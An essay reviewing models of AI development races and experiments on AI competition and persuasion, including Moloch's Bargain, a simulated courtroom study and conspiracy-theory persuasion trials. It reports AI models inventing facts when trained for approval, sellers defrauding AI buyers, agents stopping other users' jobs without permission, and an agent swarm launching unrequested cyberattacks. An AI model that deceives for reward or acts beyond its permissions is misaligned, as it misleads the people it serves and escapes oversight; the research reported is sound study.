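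Dai blames insufficiently careful thinking, mixed with a wish to be the hero who saves the world. Another participant replied that Yudkowsky's example undermines Dai's remedy, because he was the forum's best-known advocate of careful thinking and still pursued the plan. If so, better reasoning may do less to prevent races than its advocates hope, at least when the reasoners badly want to win.

### What the critics say

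The premise that AI is coming anyway is partly self-fulfilling, because each company that acts on it makes it more likely to be true. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) argues against this premise, saying that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because regulation determines which uses of a technology are profitable. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic calls its own forecast more likely than not, but acknowledges that working on AI may have biased its judgment.

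Between countries, the premise becomes "if we don't build it, they will". People often describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. A philosophy teacher's LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes this description. If building the technology fast is dangerous enough to the builder, a country that expects its rival to stop would rather stop too. It then needs assurance that its rival will stop, which wouldn't help in a true prisoner's dilemma because the country would still do better by racing.

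*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that racing leaves less time for safety research, makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on that research, and leads to secrecy that hinders public debate about the risks. Obstacles to public debate directly affect whether a society can reason well about AI. The paper adds that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

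Other critics doubt that a careful company will stay careful. In *Anthropic*, his notes on *Core Views*, the software designer Andy Matuschak objects that the document doesn't discuss anybody's incentives, although the founders, investors and staff would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. He also asks why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Amodei's story about recruits partly answers this, though it is Anthropic's own account of its effect on others. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* says an employee told them that the company wanted to stay near the front but not at the front, to avoid speeding up the race. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, another forum post, contends that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the same impression and later released models that advanced the frontier. The record of what companies did under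 pressure deserves more weight than anyone's recollection of what they intended.

In September 2026 Amodei himself called for the industry to slow the improvement of AI's capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. He proposes putting outside evaluators in each company, then coordinating among companies in democracies, then attempting an agreement with authoritarian governments.

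Altman and Musk backed him, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that the big companies kept investing heavily in more capable systems. Governments were less receptive. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's side called the proposal a Cold War playbook.

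Amodei still opposes a halt and still thinks careful companies should compete. But he now believes a leading company can't make the race safe just by setting a good example, which concedes much of the critics' argument.

### Racing to the precipice

The best-known formal model of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Once a team has won, the other teams' precautions have no effect.

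The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is 1, a team can make up for any lack of skill by dropping all its precautions, but when µ is 10, dropping them hardly helps.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is called *enmity*. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

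Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and one cuts its safety by a small amount ε.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because either team's AI would work with probability *s*, and the team values its own success *e* more than its rival's. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/µ.
3. The team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous. That costs it ε/2.

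Both teams keep cutting safety as long as they gain more than they lose by it, and they stop at *s* = µ/(2*e*). With *n* teams, they stop at *s* = µ/(*en*), and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, no team gains by cutting safety, and there is no disaster.

Suppose µ = 1, *e* = 1, and two teams start from complete safety. If one team cuts safety by 0.01, its better chance of winning adds 0.01 to its expected payoff, and the added risk of disaster subtracts 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting until *s* = 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%. Neither team is more likely to win than before, and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

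Knowledge of capabilities usually makes the result worse. If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which is *x*/2 for our two teams. The stronger team wins, and the higher of two random capabilities averages two thirds, so the winner's safety averages one third and the risk is 67%.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. To catch up, the second team would have to make its AI less safe than the leader's by Δ, and it gives up if it would rather lose than take that extra risk. This happens only if the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader can't be any safer than that and still be sure of staying ahead. A leader who is barely ahead therefore takes hardly any precautions. For two teams the average gap is one third, and the risk is again 67%.

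Weaker enmity helps, and so does making skill matter more. These are the chances of disaster for two teams, from the paper's formulas:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually means more danger. With five teams, µ = 1 and full enmity, the figures in the first row become 80%, 83% and 83%. But when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against many others. At enmity 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

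Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so their model leaves out Anthropic's claim to be a different kind of competitor. We can include that claim by inventing a variant that keeps µ = 1 and teams that don't know any capabilities, but adds one public-spirited team with zero enmity, which only wants somebody's AI to work. If this team replaces one of two hostile teams, the risk falls from 50% to about 12%. If it joins two hostile teams that would have raced anyway, the risk rises to about 54%, because the hostile teams cut more corners to stay ahead of a third competitor. But if it takes the place of a third hostile team that would otherwise have entered, it lowers the risk from 67% to about 54%.

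In this variant, the calculated bet succeeds only if the careful company displaces a careless one rather than adding another competitor. Even the public-spirited team in the three-team race doesn't choose complete safety. It chooses a safety level of about 0.68, because its precautions protect people only if it wins.

### Can rivals hold back?

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, but real companies can watch one another and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at its own steady rate. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible. Both firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, the leader waits for safety to catch up, purely out of self-interest. At intermediate levels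 of risk, racing and waiting are both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

Restraint is harder to sustain here if a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Knowing about a rival's progress therefore helps, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* it increases the danger. The results are compatible because teams in that model can use the information only to decide how much to skimp on safety, while firms here can slow down in return for a rival's slowing down. This is a reason to favour evaluators inside companies, if there is also some agreement for them to verify.

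The economist Li Gan (2026) quantifies the pressure to race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan adopts a scenario in which three labs at full speed need 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If the labs bound themselves to a common rule that maximised their own joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 6%. With no such rule, but also no contest for commercial leadership, the chance would be about 12%.

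The contest therefore seems to cause most of the harm, but Gan set its strength so that the labs in the model would devote half their computing power to research. The 75% is also an assumption. If it is 25% instead, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 91% in the main case. Gan's more general conclusions are probably more useful. One lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab, because its rivals slow down only partly. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

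Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that when an industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed rather than safety. In their model, once the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them.

Human players behave somewhat like the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were ahead in a race game were less likely to choose unsafe development, and unsafe choices persisted even when they put the player at substantial risk. This mildly supports the idea that a careful leader has room to take precautions, but it also suggests that trailing companies may take more risks.

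### Two companies that sell advice

These models are all about disasters, but similar reasoning shows when competition would penalize a company for cutting corners on accuracy. The following example and its profit figures are invented for illustration.

Two companies sell AI advice. Each can train its model for accuracy or for approval, meaning answers that people like. A company's profit depends on both choices:

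| | Rival sells accuracy | Rival sells approval |
|---|---|---|
| It sells accuracy | 5 | 2 |
| It sells approval | 7 | 3 |

A company earns more by selling approval, whether its rival sells accuracy (7 against 5) or approval (3 against 2). Both therefore sell approval and earn 3, although both would earn 5 if they both sold accuracy. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and good intentions don't solve it, because a company that insists on accuracy earns 2 while its rival earns 7, and most of the public gets its advice from the rival.

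Now suppose buyers can check answers well enough that some of them leave a company that flatters them. The lone seller of approval now earns 4 instead of 7, and the other numbers stay the same. Neither company gains by switching alone, whether both sell accuracy (it would earn 4 instead of 5) or both sell approval (2 instead of 3). The market can therefore stay in either state, depending on where it starts. A company that thinks its rival will choose accuracy with probability *p* expects to earn 2 + 3*p* from accuracy and 3 + *p* from approval, so it should choose accuracy when *p* is more than one half.

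A Race to the Top could work in this second market. If one company commits to accuracy and its rival believes the commitment, the rival's best response is to be accurate too. In the first market, the same commitment only loses the company customers. A principled company's ability to improve its industry therefore depends more on what its customers can find out than on its principles.

The idea that competition rewards accuracy when buyers can check it has more rigorous support. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) study a user who consults several AI models, none of which fully shares the user's aims. Their example is a doctor whose AI advisers all want the patient to do well, but each also favours a different sponsor's drugs. Because their biases differ, an average of the advisers' aims comes close to the doctor's own. Collina and colleagues prove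 that competition serves the user nearly as well as a perfectly aligned adviser would, provided that some weighted mix of the providers' aims approximates the user's and that the user can evaluate each provider and sign up with the best one.

Both conditions are hard to meet. The user has to know how good each provider's advice is, which is difficult on personal and political questions. The providers' biases also have to differ. If every company wants its users to come back tomorrow, that bias will remain however their aims are combined.

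*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) observes that users rank honesty among the qualities they most value in AI, but that their feedback in the moment favours the opposite. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between how reliably an assistant stuck to correct answers and how highly users rated it.

When buyers can't check a product's quality at all, that quality earns the seller nothing, as in the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". *Toolflation* (2026) examines AI agents that write descriptions of software tools for other agents to choose from. Agents built on every model tested exaggerated to some degree without being told to. In sixteen of the twenty simulated markets, the exaggeration stayed mild, even though exaggerating could benefit sellers. The incentive was the same in every market, so only the models' own tendency to limit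 exaggeration protected buyers. A company's training can therefore resist market pressure for a time. *Moloch's Bargain* simulates models competing for audiences to test what happens when training follows market incentives instead.

The models leave out many factors. A commenter on *AI Arms Race*, a discussion of *Racing to the Precipice*, suggests adding a government regulator, and another remark there is that developers may need some kinds of safety just to make a product work. Either change could reverse a result. In the two-company example, a fine of 3 for a company that misleads its customers while its rival doesn't would reduce its payoff from 7 to 4, as checking did. The example also assumes that a company sells one thing to one kind of buyer, but a company that sells both programming help and personal advice can be in both markets at once.

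## Simulations of AI systems competing for audiences and resources

The two-company example assumed that a company can earn more by training its model for approval than for accuracy. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how training for approval affects a model's honesty. They trained language models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users, and counted how often the models' messages were misleading. The title refers to a biblical god who demanded child sacrifice. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain?"* traces it to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off.

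### Training a model to win customers, votes and likes

El and Zou built three simulated markets. In the sales market, a model read an Amazon description of an electronics product and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. In the election market, it read the biography of a US congressional candidate and wrote a short speech. In the social media market, it read a news article and wrote a post meant to get as many likes as possible. Each market had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 others for testing.

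The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, two fairly small models that anyone can download. Training worked like this:

1. The model wrote two messages about the same item, with some reasoning before each.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played 20 different people. Each of them read both messages, commented on them and chose one.
3. El and Zou discarded the less popular message and trained the model to produce the winner, along with the reasoning that led to it.

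This method is called *rejection fine-tuning*. El and Zou also tried *text feedback*, which additionally trains the model to predict the audience's comments. Comments can show which part of a pitch worked, not just which pitch won the vote.

Each trained model then competed against its untrained original. To measure deception, El and Zou gave GPT-4o, a larger model, each message and its source and asked it a fixed question. For sales, the question was whether the pitch involved an unfair or deceptive practice, in wording taken from US consumer law. For speeches and posts, "disinformation" meant any number or statistic that wasn't in the source. GPT-4o also checked the speeches for populist language and the posts for encouragement of dangerous or illegal behaviour.

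This definition of disinformation is rather crude. When an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Pakistan, a trained model's claim of 80 counted as disinformation. A correct statistic that the model remembered from elsewhere would also count, but a false claim without a number would not. The sales question covers other kinds of invention, such as when a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material.

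### Small numbers behind large percentages

El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The abstract they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning gives the same figures.

The two numbers in each pair use different units. Two equally persuasive models would each win 50% of their contests. The trained social media model won 57.5%, and the "7.5%" is the difference in percentage points. The deception figures are relative increases from a starting rate, and most of the starting rates were low:

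| What GPT-4o flagged | Model and training | Before | After | Relative rise | Contests the trained model won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales pitches | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% | 55.9% |
| Invented numbers in speeches | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.70% | 6.97% | 22.3% | 52.4% |
| Populist language in speeches | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 26.69% | 30.01% | 12.5% | 52.4% |
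| Invented numbers in posts | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% | 4.79% | 188.6% | 57.5% |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | Qwen, text feedback | 1.60% | 1.86% | 16.3% | 57.5% |

A 14% rise in deceptive marketing therefore means about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. The 188.6% rise means about 31 more posts with invented numbers in every thousand. A reader who sees only "188.6%" could easily think that most of the posts were false, but more than 95% of them still contained no invented numbers. Even so, small rates can matter a great deal when a model writes millions of messages.

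The table also shows that the sales and election pairs combine results from different models, while the social media pair comes from a single model. Llama made the 6.3% sales gain after rejection fine-tuning, but its deceptive pitches rose by 5.7%, not 14.0%. It made the 4.9% gain in votes after text feedback, and its invented numbers rose by 26.2%, so the mixing doesn't always exaggerate the problem.

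A commenter on Language Log objected to the "spurious precision" of the percentages, and the detailed results support the complaint. GPT-4o judged the messages three times. In two of those runs, it flagged the same share of Llama's sales pitches, 2.54%, before and after text feedback. The 14% rise comes entirely from the other run, in which the share rose from 1.76% to 2.73%. The social media result is much steadier, with 1.6% to 1.8% of Qwen's posts flagged before training and 4.7% to 4.9% after. But these runs repeat only the judging, so they don't show how much the results would change if El and Zou trained the models again.

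### Did dishonesty help the models win?

Deceptive pitches can explain very little of Llama's gain in the sales market. After text feedback, its share of sales rose by 5.9 points, while deceptive pitches rose by 0.3 points. Even if every additional deceptive pitch turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would account for only 0.3 points of the gain. The rest must have come from something else, perhaps a livelier style or exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag.

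Success and dishonesty didn't always rise together. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen won only 50.1% of its sales contests, yet the share of its pitches that were deceptive rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Llama became better at attracting likes while the share of its posts containing invented numbers fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Still, the flagged behaviours became more common in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and behaviour. El and Zou compare the trained models only with untrained ones. Including a model trained on randomly chosen pitches would have shown how much of the change came from the audience's choices rather than from the additional training.

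This happened even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. Their instructions required sales pitches to be faithful to the product description, and speeches and posts to be faithful to the biography or the facts. So telling the models to be honest didn't fully counteract a reward that ignored honesty. It may have helped, but nobody can tell how much, because every model received the instruction.

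A developer can also refuse to train a model for such a purpose. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### A second audience and a test with people

*Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, deeplearning.ai's summary of the work, considers the small number of simulated people a significant limitation. The personas were also unusual, because El and Zou took all 20 from a collection of film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the comedy *Galaxy Quest*.

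El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience that GPT-4o mini played from demographic profiles giving only age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. The trained models again won more often. Populist language still rose by 19.3% on average and deceptive sales pitches by 18.0%, but the rise in invented numbers mostly disappeared. The average increase shrank from 25.4% to zero in speeches and from 71.1% to 9.2% in posts, although one Qwen model's posts still had 77.4% more. The flagged behaviours became more common in only 13 of the 20 combinations.

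They also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. Thirty-eight participants read pairs of pitches for 49 products and said which would make them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly its share with the simulated audience. This is good evidence that the model had learned to write pitches that persuade people. But at a deception rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 pitches would have been deceptive, so the result isn't evidence that people reward deception.

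The participants also had no way to check the pitches, and neither did the simulated shoppers, who saw two pitches and had to choose one. A real shopper can read reviews, return the product or buy nothing. El and Zou note that real users could use outside knowledge to penalise made-up claims, which might reduce the effect.

### A later test in a simulated courtroom

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, ran a related experiment that makes invented claims easier to detect. They used records of 1,221 trials at London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence. One model played the prosecutor and another played a juror, who reported after each of three arguments how likely they were to convict. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the increase in that probability. If a sceptical juror went from 10% to 90%, the reward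 was 0.8, regardless of how the prosecutor had persuaded them.

Against sceptical jurors, training raised the average increase from 0.37 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller Qwen3-4B. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Nearly every argument to a sceptical juror eventually included false information, compared with 73% of arguments to a neutral one. The fabrication also carried over to tasks the models hadn't trained on, such as persuading a buyer to view a house.

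This effect is much larger than the one in *Moloch's Bargain*, and here dishonesty does seem to have helped. The tactics most strongly associated with changes in belief included misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror, but also some honest ones, such as logical argument. Training rewarded both kinds alike, so it could favour whichever successful tactics the model found first.

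Some of the fabrication was unintentional. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own invented claims were true, and the models often said yes. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising their inventions, even though the inventions became more obvious. Teaching them to detect fabrications didn't reliably make them more honest. The best results came from combining guidance on acceptable tactics, a few honest examples, and a penalty in the reward for dishonest tactics. A developer that cares about honesty can therefore limit dishonesty, though some trade-off with persuasiveness remained.

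The experiment isn't a direct replication, and the same model played the juror and checked the arguments for dishonesty, so a quirk of that model could affect both. But together the two experiments make it hard to believe that a model will stay honest no matter what it is rewarded for. They provide much less evidence about how often companies use rewards like these. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta employees trained a model to write advertisements and ran A/B tests of it, so firms do train models for commercial success. Whether such a model becomes dishonest depends on what else the company rewards and checks, and on how its customers respond.

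### How simulated people differ from real ones

Simulated customers are easier to keep interested than real ones. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom eventually paid. Chen gave a model the beginning of each conversation, had it write the customer's next message, and compared that with the customer's real message.

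The model imitated the eventual buyers well. But among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Real customers wrote that they were busy and then went silent, while simulated ones asked about the price. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept considering the offer 75% of the time and real ones 45%. Telling the model that simulated customers could lose interest didn't solve the problem, because the wrong customers then lost interest. A company that trained a sales model on such an audience would overestimate how well pressure works.

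Using a more capable model to play the audience may not make the simulation more realistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people and finds that more capable models weren't reliably more realistic. The simulated users also gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did.

Simulated buyers can also be easier to cheat. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI sellers knew more than AI buyers about what the buyers needed, and they got away with widespread fraud because the buyers mostly looked at prices. In one-off dealings, the AI agents generally cooperated much less successfully than people in comparable experiments. This flaw will matter outside simulations if people start sending AI agents to shop for them, because real sellers will then be dealing with buyers like these.

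Market rules also affect how often AI sellers deceive. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tests AI sellers under three kinds of financial pressure. When sellers could back their claims with warrants, a form of guarantee, deception fell almost to zero under rising platform fees and under heavy debt. In a price war, however, deception was about as common even with warrants as in a market that relied on reputation alone. This is worrying for the use of guarantees to keep competitors honest, because a price war is the most directly competitive of the three pressures.

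Simulations can still be useful. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), attempts to interest simulated users in reliable news had effects in the same direction as in a field experiment with people. Simulations seem better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

### When everyone has their own agent

AI systems can also compete for resources on behalf of their users, which tests a society's ability to coordinate. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compare two arrangements. In one, a single AI agent serves everybody in a group. In the other, each person has their own agent, and the agents can send one another messages. The researchers tried up to five leading models in 77 scenarios, spread over four settings:

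- Researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers want their fixes included in a software release, but there isn't time to test them all.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, so routine patients have to move.
- Friends or colleagues share a food order or a booking, and one of them has a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

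The single agent did better in every setting. These are the results for two Claude models in the first three:

| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
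| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and routine patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, the single agent honoured the particular request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Selfishness explains less of this than one might expect. In the computing setting, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, but runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Opus 5 never interfered. When there aren't enough resources for every job, someone has to set priorities, and an agent that leaves everyone's jobs alone doesn't do that.

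In the food and booking setting, the main problem seems to have been timing. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in roughly a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before reading it. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of their team runs, although Opus 5 itself judged this, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its judgements against people's.

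The gap between separate agents and a single agent was small for GPT-5.6-terra when each clinic patient gave all the important facts in one call (89.6% against 89.9% success). More communication didn't always help. Opus 5's clinic agents did better when they couldn't message one another (81.0% against 69.5%), probably because they could still read shared patient notes.

Simple changes closed much of the gap, but each setting needed a different one. In the computing setting, adding a leader with no jobs of its own helped teams of every size. At the clinic, firmer instructions about booking urgent patients raised success to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5. Both results were higher than the single agents', though a single agent with the same instructions might also have improved. For food orders and bookings, appointing a leader made almost no difference. When software blocked the order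 until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without changes.

*Worse Together* included no human teams, so it can't show that AI agents coordinate worse than the people they would replace. The researchers also designed the scenarios to make users' wishes conflict, so the results can't show how often agents will fail in ordinary use. The alternative, a single agent for everybody, needs access to everyone's requests, and everyone has to trust it to weigh them fairly. That is much easier to arrange in one clinic than among rival companies or countries. Where a single agent isn't possible, somebody still has to set the rules for how the separate agents interact.

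## Experiments on whether AI persuasion favours the truth

*Moloch's Bargain* used simulated shoppers and voters, so it provides little evidence about how false claims affect people. In several large experiments, chatbots have tried to persuade real participants, sometimes under instructions to argue for things that aren't true. These experiments test an assumption behind much of the hope for AI, that true claims persuade people more than false ones when both sides argue equally hard. Researchers call this a *truth advantage*. If it exists, giving every side easy access to skilful argument should gradually make people's beliefs more accurate, but if it doesn't, AI helps whoever uses it, whether or not their claims are true.

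### A chatbot that argued people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether people believe conspiracy theories because they have never heard compelling evidence that addresses their particular reasons. Psychologists have long suspected that the theories satisfy emotional needs, in which case evidence would do little to change believers' minds. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds of conversation. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated.

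Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. This drop is relative, so someone who was 80% sure would typically be about 64% sure afterwards. Most participants still believed their theory, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. In the same article, the psychologist Robbie Sutton argues that the needs behind such beliefs remain.

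The chatbot seems to have persuaded people with accurate information. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of its claims true and the rest misleading, according to NZ Herald's *Chats with AI bots found to damp conspiracy theory beliefs*. A version that skipped the pleasantries worked just as well. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes a later experiment in which the effect didn't depend on whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person.

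The 2024 study's data later turned out to contain errors. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers' analysis hadn't applied the screening rules as the article described them, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The finding still looks solid. The researchers' corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, posted in September 2026, covers 2,044 believers and still shows a lasting fall in belief of about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

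Old conspiracy theories are easier to rebut because people have spent decades collecting the counterarguments. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports a harder test with 1,514 Americans who believed conspiracy theories about events that had just happened, the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A conversation of about seven minutes lowered belief by around 7 points on a 100-point scale, five to seven times as much as a fact sheet did. When few facts were available, the chatbot mostly warned against jumping to conclusions.

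In all these experiments the AI argued for the side with the better evidence, so they can't show whether it persuaded people because it was right or because it was good at arguing.

### The same method in reverse

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 could continue, so every rating could rise or fall substantially. A chatbot was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and afterwards the participant rated the theory again. A fact check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

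Three of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o. One used a version without its safeguards and another the standard version, and the instructions in both allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. The third added a *truth constraint*, which limits a model to accurate claims. In this experiment, the constraint was just an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| GPT-4o version | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
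|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, with truth constraint | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

A change of 13.6 points means the average rating rose by that much on the 100-point scale, not that 13.6% of people became believers. An average can also hide differences in how much individual ratings changed. When GPT-4o without safeguards argued against a theory, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for one. So it persuaded many people that a theory might have something to it, and a smaller number to largely give one up.

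Without the truth constraint, truth had no advantage on average. The standard safeguards made little difference, since GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. Participants in these two experiments also thought the chatbot's arguments were stronger and more informative when it promoted the theory. Part of the reason may be that they liked having their suspicions taken seriously, as people tend to prefer an assistant that agrees with them.

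The truth constraint cut the effect of promoting a theory by roughly two thirds but left the effect of arguing against one about the same. Under this constraint, GPT-4o didn't really promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to. In those conversations, it often began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, it argued for the theory but had only 64% of the standard version's effect.

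What persuasive power it had left came largely from true statements that create a false impression, which researchers call *paltering*. A chatbot might truthfully say that a government has lied before and that some of its files are still secret, and leave the reader to draw the wrong conclusion. Even without the truth constraint, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief by about 11 points. A fact-checker who went through those conversations one claim at a time would find little to correct. (Costello and colleagues didn't register this experiment separately in advance and call its results exploratory, but the drop from 11.9 points to 4.6 is too large to put down to chance.)

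Corrections worked well. After hearing a case for a theory, participants were told that the AI might have misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims. In the experiment without safeguards, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended up 5.8 points lower than before the first conversation. One participant suspected that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their belief rose from 49 to 99 after they talked to the standard GPT-4o, then fell to 10 after the correction. But these corrections came within minutes, answered the specific claims the person had just heard, and followed an admission that the AI might have used false information. Few people who pick up a falsehood elsewhere will get a correction that meets all three conditions.

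### Four companies' models under the same instructions

In the fourth experiment, newer models from four companies had permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points when it promoted a theory and lowered it by 17.1 points when it argued against one. Grok 4 raised belief by 20.9 points and lowered it by 18.5, while Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 and lowered it by 25.3.

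OpenAI's GPT-5.2, by contrast, tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations where it was instructed to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused outright in 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average among the people it was supposed to convince.

In those conversations, 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude, 82.1% for Grok and 88.6% for Gemini. Claude had the largest persuasive effect of the four, despite making false claims far less often than Grok or Gemini, so persuasion didn't consistently rise with the share of false claims. However, the models differ in many other ways, and all four companies have since released newer ones.

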